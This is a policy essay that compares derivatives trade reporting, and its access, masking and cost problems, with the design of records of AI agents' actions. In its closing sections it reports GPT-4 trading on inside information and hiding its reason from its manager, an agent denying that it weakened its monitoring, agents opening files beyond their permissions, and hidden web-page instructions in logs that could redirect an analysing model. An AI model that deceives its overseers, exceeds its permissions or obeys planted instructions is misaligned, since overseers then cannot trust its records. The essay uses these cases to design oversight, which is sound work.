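Accurate reports are of little use to an authority that isn't allowed to read them. In September 2014 the FSB counted 25 trade repositories in 11 jurisdictions that were operating or had announced plans to operate. A bank with customers in London, New York and Singapore could have its swaps recorded in three databases, each under a different country's secrecy laws. An authority needed to see all three to work out what the bank owed, but hardly any authority had that access.

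### Laws that kept reports from regulators

Privacy or bank secrecy laws could keep a report from reaching a repository. The FSB found in 2015 that such barriers were widespread when a firm had to report under another country's rules. In at least twelve jurisdictions, including France, Japan and Singapore, a firm sometimes needed its counterparty's consent to report. In some cases a single standing consent could cover all future trades, but in others the firm had to ask again for every trade.

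Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the CFTC dealt with these laws by letting firms leave out the counterparty's name, known as masking. A masked report still helps to show how large the market is, but nobody can use it to add up what the unnamed party owes. Some of these authorities had also taken firms' word that a foreign law prevented them from giving the name.

Even authorities in the repository's own country could have trouble getting its data. In India and China, only the central bank could see the reports. In the United States, most authorities that wanted direct access to a repository under the CFTC had to indemnify the repository and the CFTC, which meant covering those two bodies' costs if the data led to a lawsuit. In 2015 no US authority other than the CFTC had access. Canada had no repositories, so its firms reported to American ones. The Bank of Canada would have had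 to accept the US indemnity to look directly at reports on the Canadian market.

Foreign authorities had the least access. Ten jurisdictions had no legal way to give them access to a repository's data and no specific plan to create one. The EU and the United States each had a procedure, but neither side could use the other's. EU law required an international agreement with any country that had its own repositories, and some US authorities thought this might count as a treaty, which they had no power to sign. European authorities seeking US data were held back by the US indemnity requirement. A foreign authority could in theory ask the repository's supervisor to pass on data, but the FSB found no working example.

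The FSB's members agreed to remove the barriers by June 2018 and to end masking by the end of that year. The US Congress repealed the indemnity in December 2015. The FSB (2017) reported significant action by the EU, France, Singapore and the United States, but major gaps elsewhere. In November 2018, nine years after the G20 leaders' commitment, all but three members had dealt with the barriers to full reporting, and five still allowed some masking, according to the FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018).

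### Three ways to combine the databases

An authority with permission to see several repositories still has to combine their data. The FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) compared three ways to do this.

| | One central database | Linked databases | Each authority collects its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the reports are | The central database keeps copies | They stay in the repositories; a central index shows where to find them | They stay in the repositories until an authority asks for them |
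| Who removes duplicates | The central service | The central service | The authority that asked |
| Who masks names, if necessary | The central service | The central service | Each repository or its supervisor |
| Who delivers the data | The central service | The central service | Each repository or its supervisor |

An authority might want to know how much credit protection bank X has sold on Italian government debt. With a central database, it would send one query and get one total. With linked databases, it would also send one query, but the service would use its index to find X's trades, fetch them from the repositories in London, New York and Singapore, add them up and keep only temporary copies. Under the third arrangement, the authority would make three requests under three sets of rules and combine the data itself.

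Masking causes a particular problem for the third arrangement. If bank X appears as "firm 12" in London's data and "firm 88" in New York's, the authority cannot tell that these are the same bank. A central service could give X the same code everywhere, which would let the authority add up the bank's trades without learning its name.

In the final version of its study, the FSB strongly preferred the first two models. It thought the third could meet only part of the authorities' needs, although it was the only one available. The FSB planned further work on the law, governance, technology and cost, but by November 2015 it had not started a project to build anything. No global database or index appears to have followed. The lasting results were the common identifiers and field definitions, which any of the three models would have needed.

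Twelve years later, the EU is considering a similar choice for its own territory. ESMA has described three ways to run its proposed "report once" system. National authorities could continue to collect and store the data, as they now do for securities trades. They could instead collect the data and leave storage and analysis to an EU system, or a single EU hub could handle collection, storage and analysis. ESMA did not recommend any of the three.

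The authorities that ESMA consulted expected central storage to make the data more consistent and reduce the requests they send one another. They also worried about losing access to the raw reports, including cancelled and corrected ones, or facing limits on how much they could download. A central system could be slow, and an attack or breakdown could affect everyone at once. These authorities run the national systems that a central one would replace, so they have some interest in objecting. But an analyst who gets only cleaned data cannot check whether the cleaning removed a real trade, and this would be a problem whoever ran the central system.

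### Too little access and too much

Regulators can have a legal right to see the data and still not get it from the repository. ESMA (2019) found that Regis-TR, then the second-largest repository in the EU, failed to give regulators direct and immediate access to much of its data from the start of EU reporting in February 2014 until October 2016.

| Type of record | Records affected | Share of Regis-TR's records of that type |
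|---|---|---|
| Ends of trades | 3.7 billion | 85.5% |
| Valuations | 2.9 billion | 100% |
| Collateral updates | 22 million | 100% |
| Changes to trades | 15 million | 1.6% |

Without these records, an authority may count swaps that have already ended, and it cannot tell whether a bank is losing money on an open swap or how much collateral covers the loss. Firms had paid to report all this information, but regulators could not access it directly for more than two and a half years, a failure that led to a fine of €56,000.

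Other repositories had this problem too. ESMA had already fined DTCC for an access failure. It fined a third repository, UnaVista, €238,500 for access and data integrity failures between 2016 and 2018 (ESMA, 2021). It then fined Regis-TR another €186,000 for similar breaches between 2017 and 2020 (ESMA, 2022).

ESMA's *Public Notice* (2026) reports that Regis-TR also failed to restrict British repositories' access to one of its folders after they lost their EU registration because of Brexit. ESMA treated this as three overlapping breaches and imposed a single fine of €220,000. That was part of a total of €1,374,000, the largest penalty ESMA had imposed on a repository (ESMA, 2026). Most of the rest was for unclear internal procedures and a poorly prepared launch of securities financing reports.

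The Brexit case shows that permissions can go out of date. Regis-TR had good reason to share the folder while the British repositories were registered in the EU, but nobody noticed in time that this reason no longer applied.

### What regulators did with the reports

At first, regulators used the data mostly to improve reporting. The FSB found in 2015 that many authorities were using it to check who had failed to report and where the rules needed to be clearer, and to measure how many trades went through clearing houses. The CFTC had barely been able to load its first files, and the newer repositories' data were still too poor for anyone to map which firms would suffer if another firm failed.

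Regulators could do more with older systems. One authority, which the FSB does not name, searched daily reports for "atypical" swaps, such as pairs with the same parties, rates, trading date and closing date. Its supervisors could then ask why two firms had made the same unusual deal twice. The search didn't require a complicated model, but it relied on both parties' names and exact dates, so it would not have worked on masked data.

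*Shedding light on dark markets*, a 2016 study by Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), gave the first broad map of the EU market. It used the new reports to describe who traded interest rate, currency and credit derivatives with whom, and found a small group of large dealers at the centre of the trading. Most people in the market would have expected this, but authorities could now measure it from trade data.

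The data later became part of routine supervision. According to ESMA, repositories now send authorities a daily list of about 35 million open derivatives, and there are another 53 million new or updated records each day. During the energy crisis of 2022–23, national authorities looked at the data almost every day. A sudden rise in gas or power prices can require energy companies to hand over large amounts of collateral on their derivatives at short notice. In 2023, when several American regional banks were in trouble, authorities used the data to check whether firms in their own countries had exposures to them.

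The British pension crisis of September 2022 required more detailed calculations. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use swaps and borrowed money to match pensions that fall due decades later. When the government announced large tax cuts, interest rates on its bonds jumped. The funds had to post more collateral and sold bonds to raise it, which pushed rates up further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop this cycle.

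ESMA staff later used EU derivatives reports to test how well such funds could withstand another shock. They used the terms of each swap to recalculate its value after interest rate rises of different sizes, then estimated how much extra collateral the funds would need. For example, a fund that receives a fixed rate on £100 million for 20 years loses roughly £14 million if rates rise by one percentage point. The loss on a two-year swap of the same size is only about £2 million, so the notional amount alone would be a poor measure of the risk.

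The funds had borrowed against their bonds as well as using swaps, so ESMA combined the derivatives reports with reports on securities financing and on the funds themselves. Many of the funds were in Ireland and Luxembourg, although the pensioners and the bonds were British. An authority in London with access only to British reports would have seen at most one side of many of these contracts.

The clearest case of regulators using the data to make a decision is the setting of the EU's clearing thresholds. A company whose derivatives exceed a threshold has to put certain standard contracts through a clearing house. When the law changed how companies measure their positions, ESMA had to set new thresholds. It used the reports to identify which companies would exceed each proposed threshold and their share of the market. It could then choose thresholds that left out most companies but still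 covered the largest share of the contracts.

The evidence for the other uses is weaker. ESMA describes what authorities looked at during the energy crisis but does not identify a decision that would have been different without the reports. The authorities supplied these accounts themselves, and they have an interest in showing that an expensive system is useful. Even so, ESMA acknowledges that poor data quality is still a "significant impediment" to the ECB's work on derivatives risks, more than eleven years after EU reporting began.

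### The swaps that nobody added up

Archegos, the private investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Archegos used total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so the client does not appear among the shareholders. Archegos had large swaps on the same few companies with several banks, and each bank could see only its own swaps with the firm.

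A regulator with reports from all the banks could have added the positions together, but US law divides swaps between two regulators. The CFTC had received reports on interest rate and credit swaps since the end of 2012 and on most other kinds since early 2013. Swaps on single shares are regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The FSB noted in 2015 that no repository was yet registered with the SEC. The SEC's reporting rules for these swaps took effect on 8 November 2021, more than seven months after the collapse.

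Europe already required banks to report such contracts, so it did not have the legal gap that the US had. *Leverage and derivatives – the case of Archegos*, which ESMA staff published in May 2022, more than a year after the losses, uses EU reports to show how Archegos rapidly increased its positions in the weeks before it failed. Much of the necessary data therefore existed in Europe, but it could have served as a warning only if someone had been looking for large positions by one client across several banks.

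### What reporting costs

ESMA estimated in July 2026 that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on EU reporting of derivatives, securities trades and securities financing. The authorities it surveyed, 18 national ones plus the ECB and ESRB, spend about €19 million in total. On these figures, firms spend more than €50 for every euro the authorities spend. The total leaves out some national authorities, but six of those surveyed accounted for 72% of it, so adding the missing ones would probably not change the comparison much.

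The cost figures for firms come from a small survey. The consultancy Deloitte collected costs from 30 organisations that had volunteered, including banks, funds, non-financial companies and market operators. Using three methods, ESMA worked out a cost per record and multiplied it by the number of records in its own databases.

| How ESMA weighted the 30 answers | Cost a year now | One-off cost of change | Cost a year if firms report once | Saving |
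|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the real mix of reporting organisations | €1.62 billion | €1.54 billion | €1.27 billion | 22% |
| By the mix in Deloitte's survey | €1.04 billion | €0.91 billion | €0.79 billion | 24% |
| Without weights | €4.18 billion | €3.65 billion | €3.17 billion | 24% |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest, although all three use the same answers. The savings of "up to €1 billion" a year that ESMA announced come from the method without weights. The percentages are much closer together, which ESMA finds somewhat reassuring. But if the 30 organisations overestimated the saving, all three methods would overestimate it too.

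The organisations also had to estimate the cost of a system that nobody had designed yet and that ESMA does not expect to be ready before the second half of 2031. ESMA calculates that firms would recover the cost of the change within three to four years. The survey answers suggest that non-financial companies would recover only about 30% of their costs in ten years, though ESMA suspects that they could not separate the cost of EU reporting from other compliance work. Authorities expect their running costs to fall by 9–11%.

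None of this shows whether reporting is worth the money, because the study compares the cost of the present system with the cost of a simpler one and does not estimate the value of what authorities learn from the data. Helping to prevent a single loss on the scale of Archegos could cover several years of reporting costs at the middle estimate, but nobody has shown that the reports have done so.

The cost per record matters for AI agents because one agent can produce a great many records. ESMA's three methods of estimating the cost of trade reporting, applied to about 44 billion records, give between 2 and 10 cents per record. At that rate, the operator of an agent that produces 10,000 records a day would pay between €86,000 and €346,000 a year. The true figure should be far lower, because software writes agent records automatically and much of the cost of trade reporting comes from overlapping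 rules. Still, the cost is a good reason not to send every record to an authority just because the software can.

### Which authority would ask what

The EU limits each authority's access to derivatives reports based on its job. ESMA and the ESRB can see all transactions. The energy regulators' agency sees only contracts on energy and emission allowances, and a national authority sees transactions that involve the firms and markets it supervises. Records of AI agents' actions need a similar division, because the authorities that might use them would ask different questions.

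| Authority | Question | Data it needs | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | How many payments would stop if one model or platform failed? | Daily totals by model, platform and payment service | Central store of totals |
| Product safety authority | Does one version of an agent make more mistakes than others? | Number of actions, and of cancelled or reversed actions, by version | Linked stores |
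| Cybersecurity agency | Which agents have read a particular hidden instruction? | A search of many logs, with answers within hours | Linked stores |
| Competition authority | Are rival sellers' agents keeping prices high? | Times and sizes of price changes, then selected reasoning traces | Marketplace data first, then access on request |
| Accident investigator or court | Why did A's agent order 10,000 parts? | Full logs of one purchase | Access on request |

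Central storage suits the central bank because it needs the same few numbers every day and may need them urgently in a crisis. It does not need to know who bought what, so C could report that agents on P made 40,000 payments worth €12 million on a given day without naming any buyers. If every payment service did this, the central bank could see how much commerce depended on P before P broke down.

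Linked stores suit questions that nobody can predict. The forty parts makers with the same faulty sales agent each took back one oversized order in a month. An authority could ask the platforms that run such agents to count orders and returns by agent version, and might get this answer:

| Version of the sales agent | Orders | Returned as oversized | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version the forty companies use | 80,000 | 40 | 1 in 2,000 |
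| All other versions | 240,000 | 12 | 1 in 20,000 |

Together, the returns show a rate ten times higher than normal. The authority would learn this without seeing customers' names, prices or the text of any order. It would need a central index of which platforms run which versions, and the platforms would have to define a returned order the same way. The index would contain no orders, so an intruder would find much less in it than in a central database.

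Some questions require the authority to follow one company across several stores without learning its name. This raises the FSB's masking problem again, because P and C must replace A's name with the same code. The code must depend on a secret key as well as A's LEI. If it were only a hash of the LEI, anyone could identify A by hashing every LEI on the public list, which would take seconds because the list had only about 1.8 million entries in early 2021. The operator of the index could hold the key and apply it for both companies.

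Access on request is enough for a single mistaken order if someone knows about the mistake. Incident reporting laws can alert the authority to serious harm, but in a commercial dispute the first notice would normally come from A. The authority could then use reference 7731 to find the right records without searching the rest of A's business.

With linked stores or access on request, as with Regis-TR, the authority discovers that access doesn't work only when it tries to use it. It should therefore send each store a small test query every month. It would do best to request the records of a known set of staged purchases, from the employee's instruction to the cancellation or delivery. The data missing from Regis-TR were mostly records of trades being updated or ended, so a test that covered only new trades might have found nothing wrong.

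Permissions should expire unless someone renews them, perhaps every year, so that an agency loses access if its legal mandate ends. Each store should record who made each query and what they asked for, and share those records with a second authority, such as the data protection regulator. Otherwise an official could look up a competitor of a relative's business without anyone knowing.

### One purchase, five countries

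Suppose A is in Germany, P in Ireland, M in the United States, B in Japan and C in the United Kingdom. A asks a German authority to find out why its agent ordered 10,000 parts. A can hand over its own records, but the authority has to get the rest from four organisations abroad, and each might send more than the authority needs.

| Record holder | What the authority needs first | What might come with it |
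|---|---|---|
| Platform P, Ireland | The handover to the sub-agent, the order, and the result of any checks | The employee's other messages and A's unrelated purchases |
| Developer M, United States | The model version and the response that produced the order | P's confidential instructions to the model, and anything personal the employee typed |
| Supplier B, Japan | The quotation and the order as it arrived | A's discounts and the design of B's sales agent |
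| Payment service C, United Kingdom | The amount, the time and the authorisation | Bank details and A's other payments |

The authority can avoid most of this material if it asks in stages. It would start with the core fields and the purchase extension, which show 1,000 parts in one record and 10,000 in another and contain no free text. If the quantity in the handover to the sub-agent was already 10,000, the authority could leave B and C alone and ask P and M for the text around that message. If it was 1,000, the authority would read B's quotation next. It would need the full session only if these steps did not explain the order.

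This order of work also fits EU data protection law, which allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. P should replace the employee's name with a code before it sends anything, since the name does not help to explain the quantity. Free text is harder to clean. An employee who writes "order these before my operation on Friday" has put health information into a purchasing log. Software that looks for names and account numbers may miss it, so someone at P would have to read the extract before sending it.

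Trade secrets need different treatment, because the confidential part may be the evidence. If B's sales agent quotes prices misleadingly, its instructions could explain the whole mistake, and B has an obvious reason to call them secret. B should not be able to decide alone whether they are. It could let an investigator read the instructions at its offices and take notes but no copies. A court or an independent expert could settle disputes over what the investigator may publish. M could do the same for its filters and hidden instructions. Prices can usually stay out of the file, because the investigator needs the quantities and the pack size.

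Borders could cause the longest delays. Because P is also in the EU, the German authority can ask its Irish counterpart for help under EU law, if the law covers this kind of case. For M, B and C, it would have to find an authority in each country with the power to ask and permission to share the answer. Similarly, if A were American and a US agency ordered P to hand over personal data from Ireland, EU law would generally recognise the order only under an international agreement, although P might have another legal basis for sending the data. US and European derivatives regulators were in a similar position in 2015.

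Standing consent could remove part of the problem. A's contracts with P, B and C could state that each may give the records of a disputed purchase to a named list of authorities, including foreign ones. A has no contract with M, so P would have to put the same term in its own contract with M. Companies can agree in this way to share their commercial information, but they cannot consent for the employee, whose personal data would still need a separate legal basis.

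Even if consent is given, the record may already be gone. M might delete the reasoning trace after 30 days, and a request that passes through two governments could easily take longer. The authority therefore needs a quick way to have records preserved before anyone decides whether it may see them. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, already provides this for criminal cases. One country can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. A similar rule could cover agent records in serious incidents that are not crimes. On receiving reference 7731, each holder would preserve the matching records and confirm that it had them, without revealing their contents.

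Authorities in five countries could test this before they need it by staging one mistaken purchase between volunteer companies, sending the freeze requests on the same day and timing each holder's response. They would then request the records. If four sets arrived within a week and M's took three months, the authorities would know which agreement to negotiate first.

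## Where AI agent logs differ from trade reports

Derivatives reporting may be a poor guide to agent logs because software can now read messy data far better than it could in 2013, and because an agent's action is a different kind of event from a swap.

### Whether AI can replace a common format

When more than 70 dealers sent the CFTC swap data in their own formats, its programs crashed. A language model could now look at a sample of each dealer's files, work out which fields mean the same thing, and write a program to convert them all. An authority could let each platform choose its own log format and convert the logs only when it needs them. Operators would avoid the cost of adapting to a schema that changes every few years. The authority could also convert the same logs again to answer a new question, whereas reports under a fixed schema lack any field the schema left out.

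Tests on derivatives contracts give this argument some support. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for CSA Clause Extraction and CDM Representation* (2025), ISDA tested eight language models on collateral agreements, which set out when one party must hand over cash or securities to cover what it may owe. The models had to find five clauses and convert them into the Common Domain Model (CDM), a standard machine-readable description of trades and contracts. Several were over 90% accurate when ISDA gave them background on such agreements. Accuracy reached 100% in some cases for simple clauses, but clauses with more varied wording were harder.

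If a model gets each clause right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right in only 59% of agreements. But models have improved since that test, and logs should be easier than contracts because the same software writes every record the same way. Model size may not matter much. *Resource-Efficient LLM Application for Structured Transformation of Unstructured Financial Contracts* (2025) found that a small open model could compete with larger ones when a template forced its output to fit the CDM.

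Both tests had an existing standard format to convert into. An authority that converts AI agent logs itself still has to define "quantity", and it can apply that definition only if the logs contain the necessary information.

There is less evidence on trade reports. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a system that converts a bank's trade data into the CDM, produces an EMIR report and checks it against fixed rules. In the paper's example, the check flags a missing code for the company submitting the report, and a chatbot helps to correct the error. The paper gives no accuracy figure for this use.

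Elsewhere they show how a model's mistake can go unnoticed. They asked GPT-4o for Coca-Cola's return on assets in 2023, which is the year's profit divided by the average of total assets at the start and end of the year. The model swapped the two asset figures, $92.8 billion and $97.7 billion. This didn't change the average, so the model's answer of 11.25% was correct. But anyone who reused the figures to measure growth would have found that assets shrank by 5%, when they had grown by 5%.

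ESMA launched its first AI agent project in 2025. The agent reads press releases about credit ratings, compares their descriptions of rating methods with structured data on the same ratings, and flags inconsistencies. It can find these only because it has structured data to compare the text with. ESMA and several national authorities also tested AI models for detecting market abuse and are now assessing the results. ESMA gives no accuracy figures for either project.

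The derivatives industry is using AI to maintain standard formats, even though it would save a lot of money if AI made them unnecessary. ISDA turns an agreed interpretation of reporting rules into code that firms can share, and had done this for eight sets of rules by March 2026 (ISDA, 2026). In April, it said it was developing agents to convert rule changes into this code and explain the coding choices (ISDA, 2026). If the agents work, they will make it cheaper to change a schema, including one that a regulator settled on too early.

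The broadest evidence on agent logs is *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies. Most of the methods it covers for putting logs into a common form rely on rules written for each source, and need new rules when a new format appears. One prototype uses a language model to convert events as they arrive. It adapts better to changing formats, but its success rate fell as the events became more varied.

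### What AI cannot recover

Although a model can translate a field name, it can't recover an event that nobody recorded or a shared code that nobody assigned. Wang and colleagues conclude that later analysis cannot faithfully restore evidence that wasn't captured while the agent was running. They found that logs usually cover an agent's own tool calls well, but record the permissions behind each action and the links between agents less consistently. An investigator would need both to trace A's order from the employee to supplier B.

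Research on trading agents has similar gaps. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor needs to reconstruct a trade: the inputs with their times, the agent's reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The studies it reviews recorded at most three of the five.

Suppose fifty copies of A's purchasing agent each order 1,000 of the same part within a minute, and the clocks at P and B differ by several minutes. P and B each have fifty identical records. Without a shared code, an investigator can only pair them at random, and on average one of the fifty pairs will be right. A better model would not improve on this, because nothing in the records distinguishes one order from another.

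The problem is smaller for things that appear in the logs repeatedly. *CSTS* (2026), a proposal for security logs, describes how software can give each user or computer a permanent identity after logs arrive from different systems. Logs record many identifying details about a computer over time, such as its name and address, whereas an order may appear only once in each log.

The same distinction shows which problems in trade reporting AI could have solved.

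| Failure in trade reporting | Would AI analysis have cured it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70 dealer formats in the first US data | Mostly | Where dealers had filled in the fields, only the layout differed |
| Different names for the same product | Mostly | The other terms of the contract usually identify it |
| An index's roll date reported as the effective date | Partly | A model could recognise the roll date, but could not supply the right date if the report lacked it |
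| Two different UTIs for one swap | Partly | Terms and times can pair many reports, but not those of identical swaps |
| Missing valuations | Partly | A model could estimate a value from the terms and market prices, but not find the one in the firm's books |
| Merrill Lynch's 68.5 million missing reports | No | Nothing reached the repository for a model to read |
| Names masked because of secrecy laws | No | The obstacle was legal |
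| Regis-TR records that regulators could not access | No | A model would have had no more access than the regulators |

AI would have helped most with the inconsistent formats that the CFTC could not handle in 2013, and least with missing reports and blocked access, each of which lasted about two years or more. A model inside Merrill Lynch might have found the missing reports, but it would have needed statements from the bank's brokers to check against the reports the bank had filed.

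Even a detailed log may not show what caused a failure. Ren and colleagues cite Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed tasks by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%. Newer models are probably better at this. Researchers have also used models to reconstruct an agent's unrecorded reasoning from its inputs and outputs. For A's order, the reconstruction might be that the sub-agent confused packs with single parts. That would give the investigator a reason to check B's quotation, but it would still be a guess about the agent's reasoning.

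### Actions with no counterparty or agreed terms

A swap has two known parties that have agreed its terms, and each needs its own record. A's order to B is similar. But when an agent deletes a file on A's computer, no other organisation sees it. This weakens the case for having two organisations record every action, and A can't use two organisations' logs to estimate missing records of such deletions. Merrill Lynch's mistake also becomes more relevant, because A has to check the log against some other system, such as the computer's list of deleted files.

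Swaps also had established types before anyone had to report them, yet regulators took until 2018 to publish full definitions. Agents' actions have no established types. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can have different meanings. "Delete" might move a file to a recycling folder in one system and erase it permanently in another, and a program that counted deletions would count both as the same action.

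Agent records therefore need definitions even more than swap records did, but a single detailed schema for everything agents do is less realistic. Purchases and payments are the easiest place to start because they already have parties, amounts and dates. General formats for agent logs do not fully cover even these transactions. Ren and colleagues note that OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI have no field for the purpose of a financial order.

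### Actions that last seconds

The manufacturer's swap lasts five years, and the bank has to keep reporting its value. Most agent actions end within seconds and need no daily updates, so agent logs have no close equivalent to missing valuations, one of the most persistent problems in EU reporting.

Missing agent logs are harder to replace than missing trade reports. A bank that forgets to report a swap can usually write the report later from the contract in its books. An operator can't reliably recreate an agent's action by running the agent again. Ren and colleagues describe a study that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The leading models made the same decision between 50% and 96% of the time. Smaller models were almost perfectly consistent, but their answers were right only 20% to 42% of the time.

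If A's sub-agent confuses packs with parts once in every 20 orders, an investigator would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. M might also have changed the model by then. Recording the right details from the start is therefore more important for agents than for swaps.

Some agents also keep memories after an action is finished. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical trading agent that reads a false headline about the chipmaker Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares two days later and again two days after that. The loss that prompts a review comes on the ninth day. None of the agent designs they reviewed records which stored beliefs each later decision relied on.

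A's purchasing agent could have the same problem if it saved a mistaken note that B sells single parts. Every later order to B might then be ten times too large, until someone corrected the note. Swap reports must follow a contract until it ends, and the log should likewise follow the note, showing when the agent wrote it, which orders used it and when someone corrected it.

### Records made of free text

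Almost every field in a swap report contains a number, a date or a code, but much of an agent's log consists of messages, web pages and reasoning, which a fixed format can do little to organise. AI weakens the case for standard fields most for this kind of material, because it can answer questions nobody anticipated. For example, an investigator could ask a model to find every conversation in which an agent seemed unsure about pack sizes, even if the log has no field for that.

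Wang and colleagues found that the same log can be divided and labelled differently depending on the model's settings or the analyst's judgement. Two authorities could therefore count different numbers of misunderstandings in the same text. Authorities should keep the original text alongside any labels a model adds, and record which version of the model added them.

Removing names for privacy can also make a log harder to analyse. Ren and colleagues tested language models on finding violations by trading agents. When the researchers removed names that revealed each agent's role, the models' scores fell by 8 to 18 points on a 100-point scale that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. A simpler program trained on labelled examples did better than the language models.

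### Agents that write part of their own record

Unlike a swap, an AI agent can influence how its actions are reported, because it writes its own messages and reasoning, and often the summary of what it did. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 trade stocks, put it under pressure and let it learn inside information. In most runs GPT-4 used the information illegally, and its reports to its manager usually concealed why it had made the trade. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the OpenAI agent that denied weakening its monitoring was recent.

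Banks could misreport too, but independent evidence matters even more for agents because an agent may write the record of its own actions. Liu and colleagues built HarnessAudit to use only evidence that the agents could not manipulate. They found that completing a task was a poor guide to whether an agent had kept to its permissions. For example, an agent could give the right answer after opening files it was not allowed to see.

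An outside record can also reveal an honest mistake. In the Nvidia example, the agent reports owning 3,000 shares because it ordered 2,000 and then 1,000. The broker's statement shows 2,800 because the second order was only partly filled. Analyzing the agent's report alone would not reveal the 200-share error.

A log could mislead the model that analyses it. If an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, its log may contain a copy of them, and an authority's model might follow them while searching the log. Swap reports never posed this risk to the databases that stored them. Ren and colleagues propose a design that would limit the damage. Ordinary software would keep the records and compare them with outside sources, an AI system would examine the results without being able to change the records, and a person would approve the AI system's conclusions.

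### Users without a supervisor

Trade reporting relied heavily on licensed banks, brokers and clearing houses that authorities already supervised. When ESMA found errors, it knew which national authority could contact the firm. A company that uses an agent to buy machine parts has no equivalent supervisor for that agent. There is evidence that following up with firms improves their data, but without a supervisor to do it, this is the hardest lesson from derivatives to apply to agents.

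None of the supervisory texts that Ren and colleagues examined prescribes a record format for AI agents or explains how to test an agent's account of its decisions. They note that US guidance on the models banks use, revised in April 2026, excludes AI agents. US brokers must keep electronic records in a form that prevents changes or allows someone to recover the original, but the rule covers the firm's books, not an agent's internal log. Ren and colleagues also found no study that recorded how agents from different firms coordinate in a live market.

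Errors may be easier to fix in agent logs than in derivatives reports, because one correction at platform P would reach all its customers, whereas each swap dealer had to fix its own systems. Someone still has to insist on the correction, and payment services such as C, which already have supervisors, may be in the best position to do so.
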